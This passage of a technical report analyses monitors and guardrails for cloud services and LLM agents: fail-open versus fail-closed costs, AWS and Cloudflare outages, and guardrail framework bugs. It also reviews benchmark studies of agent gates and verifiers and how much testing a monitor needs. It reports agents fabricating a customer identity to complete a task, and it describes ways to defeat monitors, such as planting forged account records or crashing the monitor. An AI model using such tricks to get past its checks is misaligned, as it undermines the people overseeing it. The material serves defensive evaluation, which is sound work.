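A service with 99.99 per cent availability is down for about 53 minutes a year. Behind a fail-closed monitor with 99.9 per cent availability, it works 0.9999 × 0.999 = 99.89 per cent of the time, which means 9.6 hours of downtime a year. With five such monitors in a row, it is down for about 45 hours a year.

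The result changes little if the outages are not independent. Even if every outage of the service happened during an outage of the single monitor, total downtime would still be 8.8 hours. A fail-closed monitor has to be more reliable than the service it protects if it is to add only a little downtime.

If the monitor fails open instead, actions pass unchecked while it is down, so the service keeps its 99.99 per cent availability but runs without protection for 8.8 hours a year. A monitor that misses 5 per cent of violations while working would then miss 1 − 0.999 × 0.95, or about 5.1 per cent, overall. The service gains nearly nine hours of uptime for a small loss of protection, but this calculation assumes that violations are no more common during an outage than at other times. An attacker who can crash the monitor, or who notices that it is down, can concentrate violations in those hours.

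False blocks do similar harm but are less visible. A monitor that wrongly blocks 0.1 per cent of permitted actions refuses about as many over a year as a fail-closed monitor that is down for 8.8 hours. Because the refusals are spread over the year, they don't appear as an outage.

### Health checks that removed working machines

A monitor that never crashes can still cause an outage if its readings are wrong. During the AWS outage of October 2025, engineers had repaired the damage from the DynamoDB DNS race condition by 2:25 a.m. Pacific time. A second wave of failures began about three hours later, and a monitor made it worse.

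The monitor was the health-check system of AWS's Network Load Balancer. It regularly tests the machines that handle the traffic and removes those that fail from DNS, so that they receive no more. The DynamoDB outage had left a backlog in the system that sends network settings to newly started virtual machines. According to AWS, the consequences followed in this order:

1. The health-check system brought new machines into service before their network settings had arrived.
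2. Some checks therefore failed even though the load balancers and the machines behind them were healthy. The system removed them from DNS, then returned them when the next check succeeded.
3. This constant switching increased the load on the health-check system itself, which slowed down.
4. The delayed checks triggered an automatic failover, which took capacity out of service in whole availability zones, the separate groups of data centres within a region.
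5. Where the remaining capacity was too small for the traffic, customers got connection errors.

The failed checks also caused AWS to terminate some of the machines behind Lambda, its service for running customers' code on demand. AWS was still having difficulty starting replacements at the time.

AWS detected the problem at 6:52 a.m. At 9:36 a.m., engineers turned off automatic failover, which brought all healthy capacity back into service and ended the connection errors. They turned it back on at 2:09 p.m. AWS later announced a "velocity control" that limits how much capacity a single load balancer can remove when failed health checks trigger a failover.

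Suppose a load balancer has 100 machines, each able to handle 100 connections per second. If 7,000 connections arrive per second, the service needs at least 70 machines.

| What happens | No limit | At most 20 machines removed |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty checks reject 60 healthy machines | 40 remain, and the service is overloaded | 80 remain, and the service works |
| 25 machines really fail | 75 remain, and the service works | 80 remain, 5 of them broken, and about 6% of connections fail |
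| 60 machines really fail | 40 remain, and the service is overloaded | 80 remain, 40 of them broken, and about half of connections fail |

The limit prevents the outage in the first row, makes the outcome in the second somewhat worse, and changes little in the third, where too few working machines are left anyway. It is worth having if faulty checks are more likely than broken machines to make many checks fail at once, which is often the case. Machines tend to break one at a time, while a fault in the network or the health-check system can affect hundreds of checks at once.

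Wrong readings can also keep a monitor from acting. Google Cloud (2026) describes a power failure on 20 October 2026 at one of its British data centres, where a controller is supposed to start diesel generators when the mains supply fails. Workers had disconnected one of the two main supply lines for repairs, but the voltage sensor was on the far side of the open circuit breaker and still measured a live line. When the other line failed, the controller treated the disconnected line as a working source and left the generators off. Because of the same reading, it also blocked staff from switching to another supply remotely. The batteries, which last about five minutes, ran out before staff had switched to the standby supply. Customers had problems for just over six hours.

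The site had a second controller in reserve, but it ran the same logic and read the same sensors, so it made the same mistake. Engineers corrected the logic to check both the voltage and whether the breaker is open.

### Monitors whose evidence never reaches the decision

A monitor can also stop protecting a system without any error message, which is harder to notice than an outage. This happens when a change in the surrounding software prevents evidence from reaching the decision that depends on it. *Monitor-Validity Failures* (Liao, 2026) reports 18 confirmed failures of this kind in 11 groups of software projects for building or checking language-model applications.

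In NeMo Guardrails, a framework that puts checks around language models, a detector found a forbidden pattern in the model's output and returned a positive result. The framework let the output through anyway because no code connected the result to the decision to block, so a better detector would have made no difference.

Liao sorts the cases into four families according to where the path first breaks.

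| Family | What the monitor relies on | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Carrier (5 cases) | The evidence is attached to the object the monitor reads | A policy checker matched a forbidden tool call nested inside a message, but only the outer message carried the label "pending", so the checker discarded the match |
| Adapter (5 cases) | A positive result leads to an action | The NeMo detector's result never reached the decision to block |
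| Authority (4 cases) | The monitor reads the right one of several descriptions of an event | A text field looks harmless while the structured record contains the tool call |
| Surface (4 cases) | The monitor inspects every form of input and output | The monitor checks text messages, but the framework now also handles images or live streams |

To confirm a failure, Liao used a test called a canary contract. A canary here is a harmless marker, such as the name of a forbidden tool or a made-up password, that the monitor should catch. The test works as follows:

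1. Take two versions of the software, from just before and just after a public repair.
2. Establish from documentation, earlier tests or developers' discussions that the monitor should cover the path in question.
3. Place the canary only on the part of the path that the repair changed.
4. Check whether the monitor detects the canary.
5. Check separately whether the intended action follows, such as a block.

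The case counts only if the older version misses the canary and the newer one handles it correctly. A canary that also appears somewhere the monitor already reads would trigger a block in both versions, so its placement matters. The separate checks matter too, because the faulty version of NeMo passes step 4 and fails step 5. In five cases that Liao examined more closely, ordinary functional tests passed despite the fault.

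In 14 of the 18 cases, the failure affected a point where the framework blocks, interrupts or otherwise controls an action. Three affected the evidence available to a later evaluation, and one affected only what an observer could read. In nine cases, the monitor was already supposed to cover the path. In eight others, the framework had gained a new kind of input or output, and nobody had yet extended the existing policy to cover it. Liao put the remaining case in neither group.

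Liao warns that these counts don't show how common such failures are, because the study selected cases that could be reproduced reliably. A random batch of 55 accepted code changes contained no confirmed case, and a later review of 300 recently closed proposals found one. Those figures aren't failure rates either, because every search started from repairs and would therefore miss failures that nobody had noticed. The study also doesn't show whether the monitors had worked before the faulty version, or whether any violation got through in real use. It does establish that the failure occurs in many unrelated projects and that a small test that needs few resources can detect it.

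Operators could use the same idea on a live system. To test the rule against deleting a DNS plan in use, a program could point a dummy endpoint to a dummy plan and then request the plan's deletion. If the deletion succeeds, the monitor isn't protecting that route, even if its own status shows no fault. Operators would have to repeat the test for every route a deletion request can take, including a manual command, and after every change to the software on those routes.

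### Fail open, fail closed or fail stale

Designers can decide in advance what happens when a monitor breaks. Besides failing open or closed, a monitor can fail stale, which means the last good version stays in use.

| Policy | Where it fits | Main danger |
|---|---|---|
| Fail open | Interruptions cost more than the violations the monitor would have stopped | Attackers benefit from crashing the monitor |
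| Fail closed | Violations do lasting harm, and permitted actions can wait | A fault in the monitor becomes an outage |
| Fail stale | The fault is in a new rule file or a new model | The old version misses new threats, perhaps for a long time |

The choice between open and closed depends on costs. Let v be the number of violations that the monitor would have stopped during its outage, h the average harm from one, n the number of permitted actions in the same period, and b the average cost of blocking one. Failing open is better when

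v × h < n × b

In the earlier example, a million actions a day include ten violations, and the monitor catches 95 per cent of them. The monitor should fail open unless a violation does more than about 105,000 times as much harm as one blocked action. One monitor may need different policies for different actions. A monitor on AWS's DNS records, for example, should fail closed for deletions, because clean-ups can wait, but should probably fail open for the urgent updates that move traffic away from a failing site.

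After the June outage, Google promised to divide Service Control into separate parts that fail open, and to copy policy changes gradually instead of within seconds. Separating the parts makes it possible to treat checks differently according to the risk of failing open. If a quota check fails open, some customers exceed their quota for an hour, whereas an authorisation check that fails open may let strangers read customers' data.

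Cloudflare's *Code Orange* (2026), named after the repair programme that followed the two outages, says the company's systems now fail stale where possible. Where they can't, each one fails open or closed depending on whether reduced functionality is better than no service. For example, if Bot Management receives a file it can't read, it keeps the old one, and if the old one isn't available, it lets traffic through. Cloudflare also gives its staff backup routes to 18 key services, because its own security systems blocked engineers from tools they needed during the outages.

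Failing stale works only if the system detects that the new version is bad. A file that is readable but wrong would pass the check and replace the good one. Cloudflare's second major change, a new internal system called Snapstone, covers some of these cases. It releases configuration changes step by step, measures whether the network stays healthy and reverses the change automatically if it doesn't. The company expects that a file like the one in November would now affect only a small percentage of traffic. This is plausible for that fault, since the errors appeared immediately, but a file that only made the model miss more bots might not affect any health measurement. Gradual release also takes longer, and Cloudflare stressed in its report on the November outage that the file must go out quickly because attackers change their tactics quickly.

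Failing open also depends on the ability to recognise a fault. AWS had designed its Support Center to bypass a system that supplies account information if that system stopped responding successfully. During the October outage, the system responded with invalid data, so the bypass didn't activate and legitimate users couldn't open support cases for almost three hours. Cloudflare's old proxy had a similar weakness when it passed on a score of zero instead of signalling that no score was available.

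A monitor can safely use old rules for a while, but not an old estimate of the system's state. A day-old copy of the rule against deleting the plan in use would still work, but if the plan has changed since then, a monitor relying on a day-old record could approve deleting the current one. A monitor that loses access to current state has to either fail open, allowing actions it can't check, or fail closed, blocking them.

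### When people relax other checks

Even a monitor that works as designed can increase harm if people rely on it and become less careful elsewhere. Suppose V violations per year reach the point where a team installs a monitor, and the monitor catches a share c of them. Only (1 − c)V then get through. If the team relaxes its other checks and the number of violations rises to kV, the harm becomes (1 − c)kV, which exceeds the original V when

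k > 1 / (1 − c)

With a monitor that catches 90 per cent of violations, violations would have to increase more than tenfold before more got through than without it. With one that catches half, they would have to more than double. Smaller increases still reduce the benefit. If violations increase fourfold, the 90 per cent monitor reduces harm by 60 per cent instead of 90. If it then fails open for an hour, four times as many violations get through as in a typical hour before the team installed it.

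The formula also shows which checks a team can drop without increasing harm. Removing an earlier check that caught a share d of violations multiplies the number that reach the monitor by 1 / (1 − d). Replacing that check with the monitor therefore increases harm only if d is greater than c, that is, if the old check caught a larger share of violations than the monitor does. Auto mode's classifier caught far more dangerous commands than Anthropic's paid reviewers did, so replacing them with it would be a clear gain.

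The same classifier caught only 19 per cent of unauthorised actions in the deliberately ambiguous test that BestHub summarised. An increase of about a quarter in such violations would cancel the monitor's benefit. A single average for c can hide this difference, and a team that relaxes its checks because the average is good is most exposed to the violations its monitor catches least often.

Evidence that people relax their checks is suggestive but mostly indirect. The most direct comes from the Cloudflare outage, when some customers routed their traffic around Cloudflare to keep their sites running and lost its firewall. Aaron Turner of IANS Research told Krebs on Security that developers could have been lazy about preventing SQL injection, an attack that slips database commands into a web form, because Cloudflare had stopped such attacks. He estimated that several high-profile sites went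 without the firewall for about eight hours, and he expected attackers to notice and take advantage. One company he worked with recorded a huge increase in log entries but hadn't yet determined how many were attacks. Turner was giving his expert judgement of what may have happened, and he gave no figures for how many companies had neglected their own defences.

Experiments with programmers support part of the mechanism. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding and the Road to Secure Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which developers using an AI assistant wrote less secure code but thought it was more secure. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) cites randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin, who found that developers learning a new programming library with AI help became worse at reading and debugging code. In both cases, though, the AI was helping to write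 code, not monitoring it. *Comprehension Audits* also describes leading AI companies as moving away from human code review, partly under pressure from the amount of code that AI produces, so this trend doesn't show that people trust a monitor too much.

*Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) draws on a review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who found that people who oversee a system that is usually right stop checking it properly. This happened to experts as well as novices, and training did little to prevent it. The paper also cites Bainbridge's older observation that the more reliable automation is, the less practice people have when they need to take over. It therefore recommends placing people where they can exercise judgement competently, because adding human approval everywhere would only make them more complacent. *Threat Landscape of Vibe Coding* describes another remedy, which is to have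 developers justify a decision before they accept an AI's suggestion.

None of this research measured how many more violations occur after a team installs a monitor, so the size of k is unknown. A tenfold increase seems unlikely in most settings, but a 25% increase seems plausible. Teams can look for an increase in the monitor's log, which records the violations it stops. If correct blocks per thousand actions keep rising while the work and the attacks stay much the same, other checks have probably weakened. A team that counts only the violations that get through could miss the increase until the monitor goes down.

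## What experiments show about the protection monitors add

A monitor's log shows how many actions it blocked, but not what would have happened without it. To measure the protection it adds, researchers have to run the same system on the same tasks with and without the monitor, then compare the violations that took effect, the permitted actions the monitor stopped, the tasks the system completed, and the time or money it used. A poor monitor can look good if the comparison omits any of these measures.

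An agent may complete a task on one run and fail it on the next, so researchers repeat each task several times. In a live test, the monitor blocks actions and the agent responds, so researchers can count completed tasks. In a replay, the monitor reads traces recorded earlier. Researchers can then test several monitors on the same actions, but they can't see what the agent would have done after a block.

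### Four gates at an airline service desk

Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, ran a live test on the 50 airline tasks of τ²-bench, in which an agent handles a simulated customer's requests. The airline's tools carry out any call in the right format, even if the written policy forbids it. For example, if the agent cancels a booking against policy, the tool reports success. In 78 per cent of the failures they observed, the database ended up wrong without any error message.

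The researchers placed four rule-based monitors, which they call gates, in front of the tools. Each gate reads the proposed call and the current database, and either lets the call through or rejects it with a reason:

- The cancellation gate blocks cancellations that the fare, timing, insurance or flights already taken rule out.
- The baggage gate blocks changes that misprice free bags or remove bags against the policy.
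- The passenger gate blocks changes to the number of passengers.
- The reading gate blocks changes to any record the agent hasn't read in that session.

With GPT-4o mini as the agent, the gates raised the success rate from 29.6 to 42.0 per cent of 250 runs, a gain of 12.4 percentage points (95 per cent confidence interval 4.0 to 21.2). A replication with new random seeds and three times as many runs found a similar increase, from 30.8 to 43.1 per cent. Its confidence interval was just as wide because both rounds used the same 50 tasks. The replication makes it unlikely that the gain came from a lucky set of runs, but it can't show that the gates would help as much on other tasks.

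Most of the gain came from the 26 tasks where at least one gate blocked something. Success on these rose from 13.8 to 33.1 per cent. On the other 24, it rose from 46.7 to 51.7 per cent, a difference that could be due to chance. The agent also became more consistent, with the share of tasks it could be expected to complete five times out of five rising from 8 to 26 per cent.

In one task, a customer gives false information to obtain a forbidden cancellation. Agents with gates handled it correctly in all 16 runs, while agents without gates did so at most once in 16. The gate relies on the database, so the customer's false claims don't affect it. But in another task, the agent kept running into the same block, never found a permitted alternative and failed every time.

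Reddy and colleagues concede that part of the gain may come from the reason attached to each rejection, which the agent can use to plan its next step. They also didn't test whether emphasising the same rules in the agent's prompt would have worked as well.

### One accurate gate and one that was nearly always wrong

The researchers also compared each blocked call with the benchmark's reference solution, and counted the block as correct if the reference solution didn't make that call. This audit included a fifth gate, for basic economy fares, which they had left out of the final four. The last column gives the change in the success rate when they removed one gate from the set of five.

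| Gate | Blocks | Correct blocks | Precision | Change when removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cancellation | 161 | 161 | 100% | −2 points |
| Reading | 90 | 70 | 78% | +3 points |
| Baggage | 42 | 2 | 5% | +3 points |
| Basic economy | 18 | 15 | 83% | +6 points |
| Passenger | 9 | 9 | 100% | +4 points |

The success rate fell only when the cancellation gate was removed. The passenger gate was right every time, yet success was slightly higher without it. Differences this small may be chance, since the main comparison had a margin of more than 8 points in either direction. A correct block also doesn't guarantee a completed task, because the agent still has to find another way to help the customer.

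The baggage gate shows that fixed logic can be consistently wrong. It stopped 40 calls that the reference solution makes, and anyone looking only at the overall gain of 12.4 points would have missed this. The cancellation gate had a perfect record, but its 161 blocks came from repeated runs of the same tasks, so they cover fewer than 161 different situations.

### When the tools or the agent already follow the rules

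In the retail part of τ²-bench, the tools themselves reject many forbidden calls. On eight retail tasks, the success rate was 57.8 per cent with gates and 62.5 per cent without them. The difference could be due to chance, although the gates contributed to it by mistakenly blocking corrected calls that the tools would have accepted. Reddy and colleagues also tried a gate on 200 tasks from the Berkeley Function Calling Leaderboard, where most bad calls produce an error. The gate never fired, and the success rate was about the same with it (51.0 per cent) as without it (52.5 per cent).

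The gates also fire less often when the agent is more capable. With GPT-5.2, they fired in 43 of 250 runs, compared with 83 for GPT-4o mini. GPT-5.2's success rate still rose from 61.2 per cent without gates to 71.6 per cent with them, but the researchers didn't replicate this result, and the confidence interval for the gain extends down to 0.4 percentage points. On three tasks where gates fired, the agent did worse than without them. OpenAI has since released successors to both models, so these experiments don't show how much the gates would help a current agent.

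### A language model as the verifier

A different kind of monitor produced much worse results in *The Verifier Tax*, where Sah, Srivastava and colleagues tested two small open-weight models on the original τ-bench. Each agent ran either alone or with a planning step and a verifier. The verifier was the same language model as the agent, with different instructions that included the policy. It could reject an action and explain why, and the agent could then revise the action. After three rejections in one turn, the last proposal went through anyway, but this happened in fewer than 1.5 per cent of conversations.

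"Safe" in the table means that the agent completed the task without breaking the policy at any point.

| Agent and tasks | Completed, alone | Completed, with verifier | Safe, alone | Safe, with verifier | Tokens used |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, airline | 22.7% | 23.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 2.8 times as many |
| GPT-OSS-20B, retail | 21.2% | 21.5% | 0.0% | 0.6% | 2.6 times as many |
| GLM-4-9B, airline | 28.7% | 25.3% | 0.7% | 4.7% | 2.2 times as many |
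| GLM-4-9B, retail | 4.9% | 5.5% | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.0 times as many |

The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* suggests that safe completion rates were low because blocked agents look for another plan that bypasses the check. Unmonitored agents had safe completion rates that were just as low or lower, which gives little support to this explanation. In one run, an agent invented an identity even though there was no verifier to evade. The customer had declined to give personal details, so the agent looked up "John Doe" with the postcode 12345. The tool accepted this, and the agent completed the task.

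The verifier's reported success at intercepting violations is also hard to interpret. Sah, Srivastava and colleagues describe the 94 per cent figure as a share of forbidden actions in one place and of conversations in another. Their audit found invented or unsupported identifiers in 93.7 per cent of GPT-OSS-20B's retail conversations, so the verifier must have missed most of these. They concede that a verifier that only reads text struggles to tell where an identifier came from, and propose a fixed rule that looks for it in earlier tool results.

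Blocks alone did not seem to prevent agents from finishing. Conversations with a rejection but no tool error ended in success 18.7 per cent of the time, compared with 21.3 per cent for conversations with neither. Most of the failures therefore reflect weak agents rather than blocks. However, the study shows that a verifier can double or nearly triple computation while adding almost no safety.

### Tests made up of dangerous cases

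Some evaluations count only how many violations a monitor stops. *AGENTSPEC* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) presents a language in which each rule has a trigger, a condition and a response. One example rule requires the agent to ask the user to confirm before it transfers money to someone who isn't a family member. The researchers tested such rules on risky code, simulated robots facing household hazards, and driving scenarios that lead to traffic violations.

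The rules stopped more than 90 per cent of the unsafe code runs, all the hazardous robot actions and all the traffic violations, with delays measured in milliseconds. The rules rarely miss the dangers they cover, but these rates don't measure how often the rules would interrupt harmless work. A rule that blocked every robot action would also stop all the hazardous ones.

The researchers also had OpenAI's o1 model write rules. For the robot tasks, its rules caught 71 per cent of the hazards, and 95.6 per cent of their alarms were correct. In driving, its rules prevented violations in five of eight scenarios. In these tests, the model's rules were a useful draft but didn't match the researchers' own.

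### False alarms on harmless runs

*Formal Runtime Verification for Tool-Using LLM Agents* (Kekatos, Lekidis and colleagues, 2026) applied five generic rules to recorded runs of GPT-4o agents on AgentDojo, including both successful attacks and harmless runs. Each rule requires approval before one kind of risky action, such as deleting data, transferring money or sending information outside. The rules fired in 70.1 per cent of the 1,931 successful attacks, but also in 36 of the 123 harmless runs (29.3 per cent). On the banking tasks, they fired in 97.4 per cent of successful attacks and 79.2 per cent of harmless runs.

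This figure counts runs with at least one alarm, and a run contains several actions, so it is not a false block rate as defined earlier. The agents were never blocked, so the study also can't show how many harmless tasks would have failed.

The false alarms are partly due to the benchmark's design. In AgentDojo, the user writes a single message at the start and cannot approve anything later, so a rule that requires approval before a transfer blocks every transfer. In recorded τ-bench runs, customers gave permission before a change in 52.5 per cent of cases, so the same rules could have distinguished approved actions from unapproved ones.

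A more specific rule worked better even without approvals. It flagged only transfers to payees who hadn't appeared in earlier account data, rather than every transfer. This reduced false alarms from 44 to 24 per cent of harmless banking runs, but the rule also detected fewer successful attacks, 70.0 per cent instead of 79.2. There were only 25 harmless banking runs, but the pattern was the same in 700 such runs across all the models in the benchmark, where the specific rule removed 75 false alarms.

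An attacker could also get around the specific rule with forged data. When Kekatos and colleagues planted one line that looked like an account record, the monitor accepted the attacker as a known payee in 94 per cent of the runs it had previously flagged. They then required the payee's details to come from the result of a lookup the agent had actually made. This defeated all the planted lines without reducing the number of attacks detected or raising more false alarms. Tests on ordinary traces alone would not have shown any difference between the two versions of the rule.

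### Restarting a team of confused agents

Monitors can also look for signs of failure without checking a written constraint. *Preventing Rogue Agents Improves Multi-Agent Collaboration* (Barbi, Yoran and Geva, 2025) tested this mainly in a game where two or more agents share clues to identify one character from a group. A single confused agent can end the game with a wrong guess. The monitor is a small trained classifier that uses the probabilities the agent's language model assigns to possible next words. If these suggest the agent is too uncertain, the monitor restarts the game.

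With Qwen2.5-72B in the two-agent version, the success rate rose from 59.8 per cent to 70.1 per cent with one restart allowed, and to 72.2 per cent with two. A restart gives the team a second chance, which could improve results even if it is badly timed. To test this, the researchers used their least accurate classifier. Games lasted about as long as with the best classifier and a single restart, but the success rate was only 62.0 per cent, so most of the gain came from restarting at the right time.

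The largest gain in the game was 17.4 percentage points, for Llama 3.1 70B in a harder version. Across versions, monitored games took 1.4 to 1.9 times as many turns as unmonitored ones. In a second environment, where agents share a fish stock, the stock survived in 55 per cent of games with monitoring, up from 35 per cent without it, when the agents used one older model. That test had only 20 games, so each figure has a margin of error of about 20 points.

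Barbi and colleagues reviewed 50 interventions by the monitor. In 48 per cent, an agent had shared false information, and in 16 per cent, an agent was asking repeatedly about the same character. In 8 per cent, an agent had lost track of its role, and in 4 per cent, it had failed to recall a clue. They found no clear problem in the remaining 24 per cent, so those may have been false alarms. With a sample of 50, the true share of interventions that responded to a real problem could plausibly be from 63 to 86 per cent. The review covered only interventions, so it gives no estimate of how many problems the monitor missed.

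A false alarm does little harm in a game that can start again, but interacting services may already have acted on one another's messages by the time a monitor intervenes. In the fishing environment, the monitor could only have the agents repeat their last discussion, because they had already taken the fish. The benefit of a monitor also depends on what it resets. When it repeated only the confused agent's step and left the shared conversation unchanged, success in the guessing game was 56.6 per cent, no better than without a monitor.

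### Rules compared with language-model judges

None of these studies ran a rule-based monitor and a language-model judge on the same traces. The airline gates improved results far more than the verifier in *The Verifier Tax* did, and they needed no extra model calls. But the two studies used different agents, benchmark versions and definitions of a violation, so the type of monitor alone may not explain the difference.

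The KAIROS experiments by Hempel and colleagues come closer to a direct comparison because they tested both versions on the same tasks. Agents completed about twice as many harmless tasks when a language model judged the unclear cases as when fixed rules blocked them all, with no measurable loss of safety. In that test, the language model helped mainly by avoiding false blocks. But the version with the language model could also delay its decision, so the gain doesn't come from better judgement alone.

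Rules that check only which tools an agent calls can't detect some violations. Kekatos and colleagues replayed their five rules on R-Judge, a collection of agent records that includes privacy leaks and unsafe advice. The rules fired on 23.6 per cent of the unsafe records and 16.3 per cent of the safe ones, so an alarm was only weak evidence of a problem. The harm usually lies in what the text means. A language model could at least assess that, although the researchers didn't test one.

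The two monitors would be fairly easy to compare on equal terms, because these records are public and already labelled. Researchers could run both monitors on the same records, set them to the same false block rate and count what each one misses. They would still need a live test to learn how agents respond to each monitor's rejections.

### What determined whether a monitor helped

The results conflict less than they first appear to, because the monitors worked under different conditions.

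| Effect | Condition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Helped | The tools allow forbidden actions, and recorded facts decide whether an action is allowed | The airline cancellation gate |
| Helped | The system can return to a point before the mistake | Restarted games |
| No clear difference | The tools already enforce the rule, or agents don't try to break it | The gates in retail and on the function-calling tasks |
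| Higher cost, little more safety | The verifier can't establish the deciding fact | Invented customer identities |
| Hurt | The rule rejects permitted actions | The baggage gate |

As with Agent-C, a correct block leads to a completed task only if the agent then finds a permitted alternative.

### Whether the gains would carry over to live services

One objection to these experiments is that benchmarks contain far more violations than live systems do. Researchers choose tasks that are likely to make agents break rules, since otherwise there would be little to measure. Kekatos and colleagues scored 6,680 GPT-4o runs from AgentDojo that included an attack and only 123 that did not. Reddy and colleagues looked for a second benchmark to confirm their result, but agents rarely broke the rules in the closest candidate, a simulated office called WorkBench. Only one of the five gates the researchers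 tried there ever fired.

The gain also depends on the choice of tasks. The same gates raised success by 30 percentage points, instead of 12.4, on eight airline tasks selected because they had many violations.

A rough calculation shows what this could mean for a live service. On the airline tasks where a gate fired, success rose by 19.2 points. Suppose that only a share v of live requests resemble those tasks, and that the gates rescue the same proportion of them. The gain is then 19.2 × v points. Wrong blocks among the other requests cancel it if they cause a share f of those requests to fail, where

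f = 0.192 × v / (1 − v)

| Share of requests like those on which a gate fired | Gain in completed requests | Failures among other requests that would cancel it |
|---|---|---|
| 52%, as in the benchmark | 10 points | 20.8% |
| 1% | 0.19 points | 0.19% |
| 0.1% | 0.019 points | 0.019% |

In the benchmark, a gate could ruin a fifth of the other requests before it did more harm than good. If violations are rare, a gate that ruins one request in 500 may do as much harm as good. This calculation counts only completed requests, and preventing one wrongful cancellation may be worth more than completing several routine requests. But it supports the objection for the overall gains.

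The objection is even stronger for monitors that raise many false alarms. If one run in a thousand contained a successful attack and the five generic rules fired at the rates measured on AgentDojo, only about one alarm in 420 would be correct.

An experiment by Zheng and colleagues varied the share of harmless changes. They had 16 programs change a database at random moments while agents prepared their own writes. The version guard, which blocks a write after any change to the record, wrongly stopped 4.8 per cent of the agents' attempts when 10 per cent of the changes were harmless, and 45.5 per cent when 70 per cent were harmless. The predicate guard, which checks only the facts the action depends on, stopped no harmless attempts, whatever the share. When 70 per cent of the changes were harmless, agents safely completed 77.8 per cent of their attempts with the predicate guard and 33.5 per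 cent with the version guard.

The objection is therefore much weaker against a precise rule, which prevents few violations when violations are rare but also obstructs little and needs hardly any computation. A language-model verifier that reviews every action still uses computation and blocks some legitimate actions, even when there is nothing to catch. A low rate of violations is a reason to prefer narrow rules that need little computation where the relevant facts are recorded, but not a reason to do without monitors altogether.

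Measurements from live services could settle how much protection monitors add, but none of these experiments compares a service's violations before and after it installed a monitor. Anthropic's published figures on auto mode don't show how many of its blocks in real sessions prevented harm. Incident reports from Google and Cloudflare detail the outages that monitors caused, but a violation that a monitor prevents usually produces no report. A simple before-and-after count could also mislead, because companies keep changing their models, tools and permissions, which could raise or lower the number of violations.

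## How much testing a monitor needs before it can be relied on

Before relying on a monitor, a team needs an upper limit on the share of violations the monitor will miss in the team's own system. Benchmarks can't provide this limit because their violations and permitted actions differ from those in live use. The team therefore has to run its own test, and the more violations the test includes, the lower the limit it can establish.

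### How many violations a test needs

Suppose a monitor misses a share m of violations, and each miss is independent of the others. The probability that it catches all n violations in a test is

(1 − m)ⁿ

A poor monitor can easily pass a short test. For example, one that misses 10 per cent of violations has a 35 per cent chance of catching ten in a row. If misses are independent, a monitor with miss rate m has a (1 − m)^n chance of catching all n violations in a test. To claim with 95 per cent confidence that the miss rate is below m, the team needs the monitor to catch every violation in a test long enough to make that chance at most 5 per cent. This requires at least n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − m) violations, which is about 3/m when m is small.

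| Claim about the miss rate | Violations needed if the monitor misses none | Violations needed if it misses one | Time at ten violations a day, none missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10% | 29 | 46 | 3 days |
| Below 1% | 299 | 473 | 30 days |
| Below 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,742 | 300 days |
| Below 0.01% | 29,956 | about 47,400 | 8 years |

A monitor has a good chance of passing only if its true miss rate is far below the 0.1 per cent limit. If the rate is 0.05 per cent, the monitor has a 22 per cent chance of catching all 2,995 violations. If it is 0.01 per cent, the chance is 74 per cent.

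The 300-day figure also holds only if something other than the monitor identifies the violations. The monitor's own log of blocks contains only the violations it caught, so a miss rate measured from that log is zero however many it missed. Searching the allowed actions by hand is impractical when violations are rare. With a million actions and ten violations a day, and a miss rate of 5 per cent, reviewers would have to check about two million allowed actions, on average, to find one miss. Outages and complaints reveal some misses, but only those that cause visible harm.

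The false block rate is much easier to measure. At a million actions a day, 3,000 permitted actions arrive in under five minutes, and reviewers need to examine only the ones the monitor blocked.

Similar test cases provide less evidence than the same number of distinct ones. If 3,000 violations are variations on 100 situations, and the monitor treats all variations of a situation alike, they provide only as much evidence as 100 violations. Catching them all would show that the miss rate is below 3 per cent, not below 0.1 per cent.

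### FAME: 29 of 31 failures caught

Many published tests are far smaller. In *Taming Silent Failures*, Yang and Wang (2025) present FAME, which generates monitors from formal rules. They tested one monitor on a neural network that detects pedestrians in a simulated car's camera images. The network's failures are silent, meaning that it outputs a wrong answer without an error message. For any object within 30 metres ahead that the network classified as a pedestrian, the rule required a detection confidence above 0.8 in at least 90 per cent of frames.

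In 100 normal runs, the monitor raised no false alarms. In 100 difficult runs, with rain, fog, glare or partly hidden pedestrians, the network failed 31 times and the monitor caught 29 of the failures. Yang and Wang give an exact 95 per cent interval only for the false alarms, but the same method works for the missed failures. The upper end of the interval is the rate at which there would be a 2.5 per cent chance of seeing as few events as were observed, or fewer, and the lower end is the rate at which there would be the same chance of seeing as many, or more. If no events occur, the lower end is zero.

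| | Observed | Exact 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures missed | 2 of 31 (6.5%) | 0.8% to 21.4% |
| Normal runs with a false alarm | 0 of 100 (0%) | 0% to 3.6% |

The monitor might therefore miss as few as one failure in 125 or more than one in five. The interval for false alarms is also wide enough to matter. If one run in 1,000 on real roads contained a silent failure, the share of alarms that were correct could range from all of them, with no false alarms, to about one in 40, with false alarms in 3.6 per cent of runs.

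These intervals cover only chance variation between similar runs. Yang and Wang don't report how often the monitor raised false alarms in the 69 difficult runs where the network did not fail, although fog and glare are likely to make its confidence fluctuate. Their design process adjusts thresholds using both normal and difficult cases, and they don't state whether they kept the test runs separate from those cases.

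Yang and Wang also describe logging a failure whenever the network's output broke the same rule that the monitor checks. A high detection rate on such failures mainly confirms that the monitor's code computes the rule correctly. The two misses are better evidence of whether the rule captures the danger. In both, the network confidently classified a pedestrian as something else, such as a statue, which the rule did not cover. They propose a new rule that the network must never label a real pedestrian a statue. The simulator records which objects are really pedestrians, but a car on the road would need another sensor or detector to identify them.

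At the same failure rate, about 965 difficult runs would produce the 299 failures needed to show a miss rate below 1 per cent, if the monitor caught them all. A simulator makes such a test practical, but the result would apply only to this rule, this network and the conditions the simulator reproduces.

### Why testing can't establish very low failure rates

Some reliability requirements are too strict for any realistic test to verify. Butler and Finelli made this argument about life-critical software, such as flight control, where the permitted failure rate can be as low as one failure in a billion hours. If a system fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, it runs for T hours without failing with probability e^(−λT). This probability falls to 0.05 when T ≈ 3/λ.

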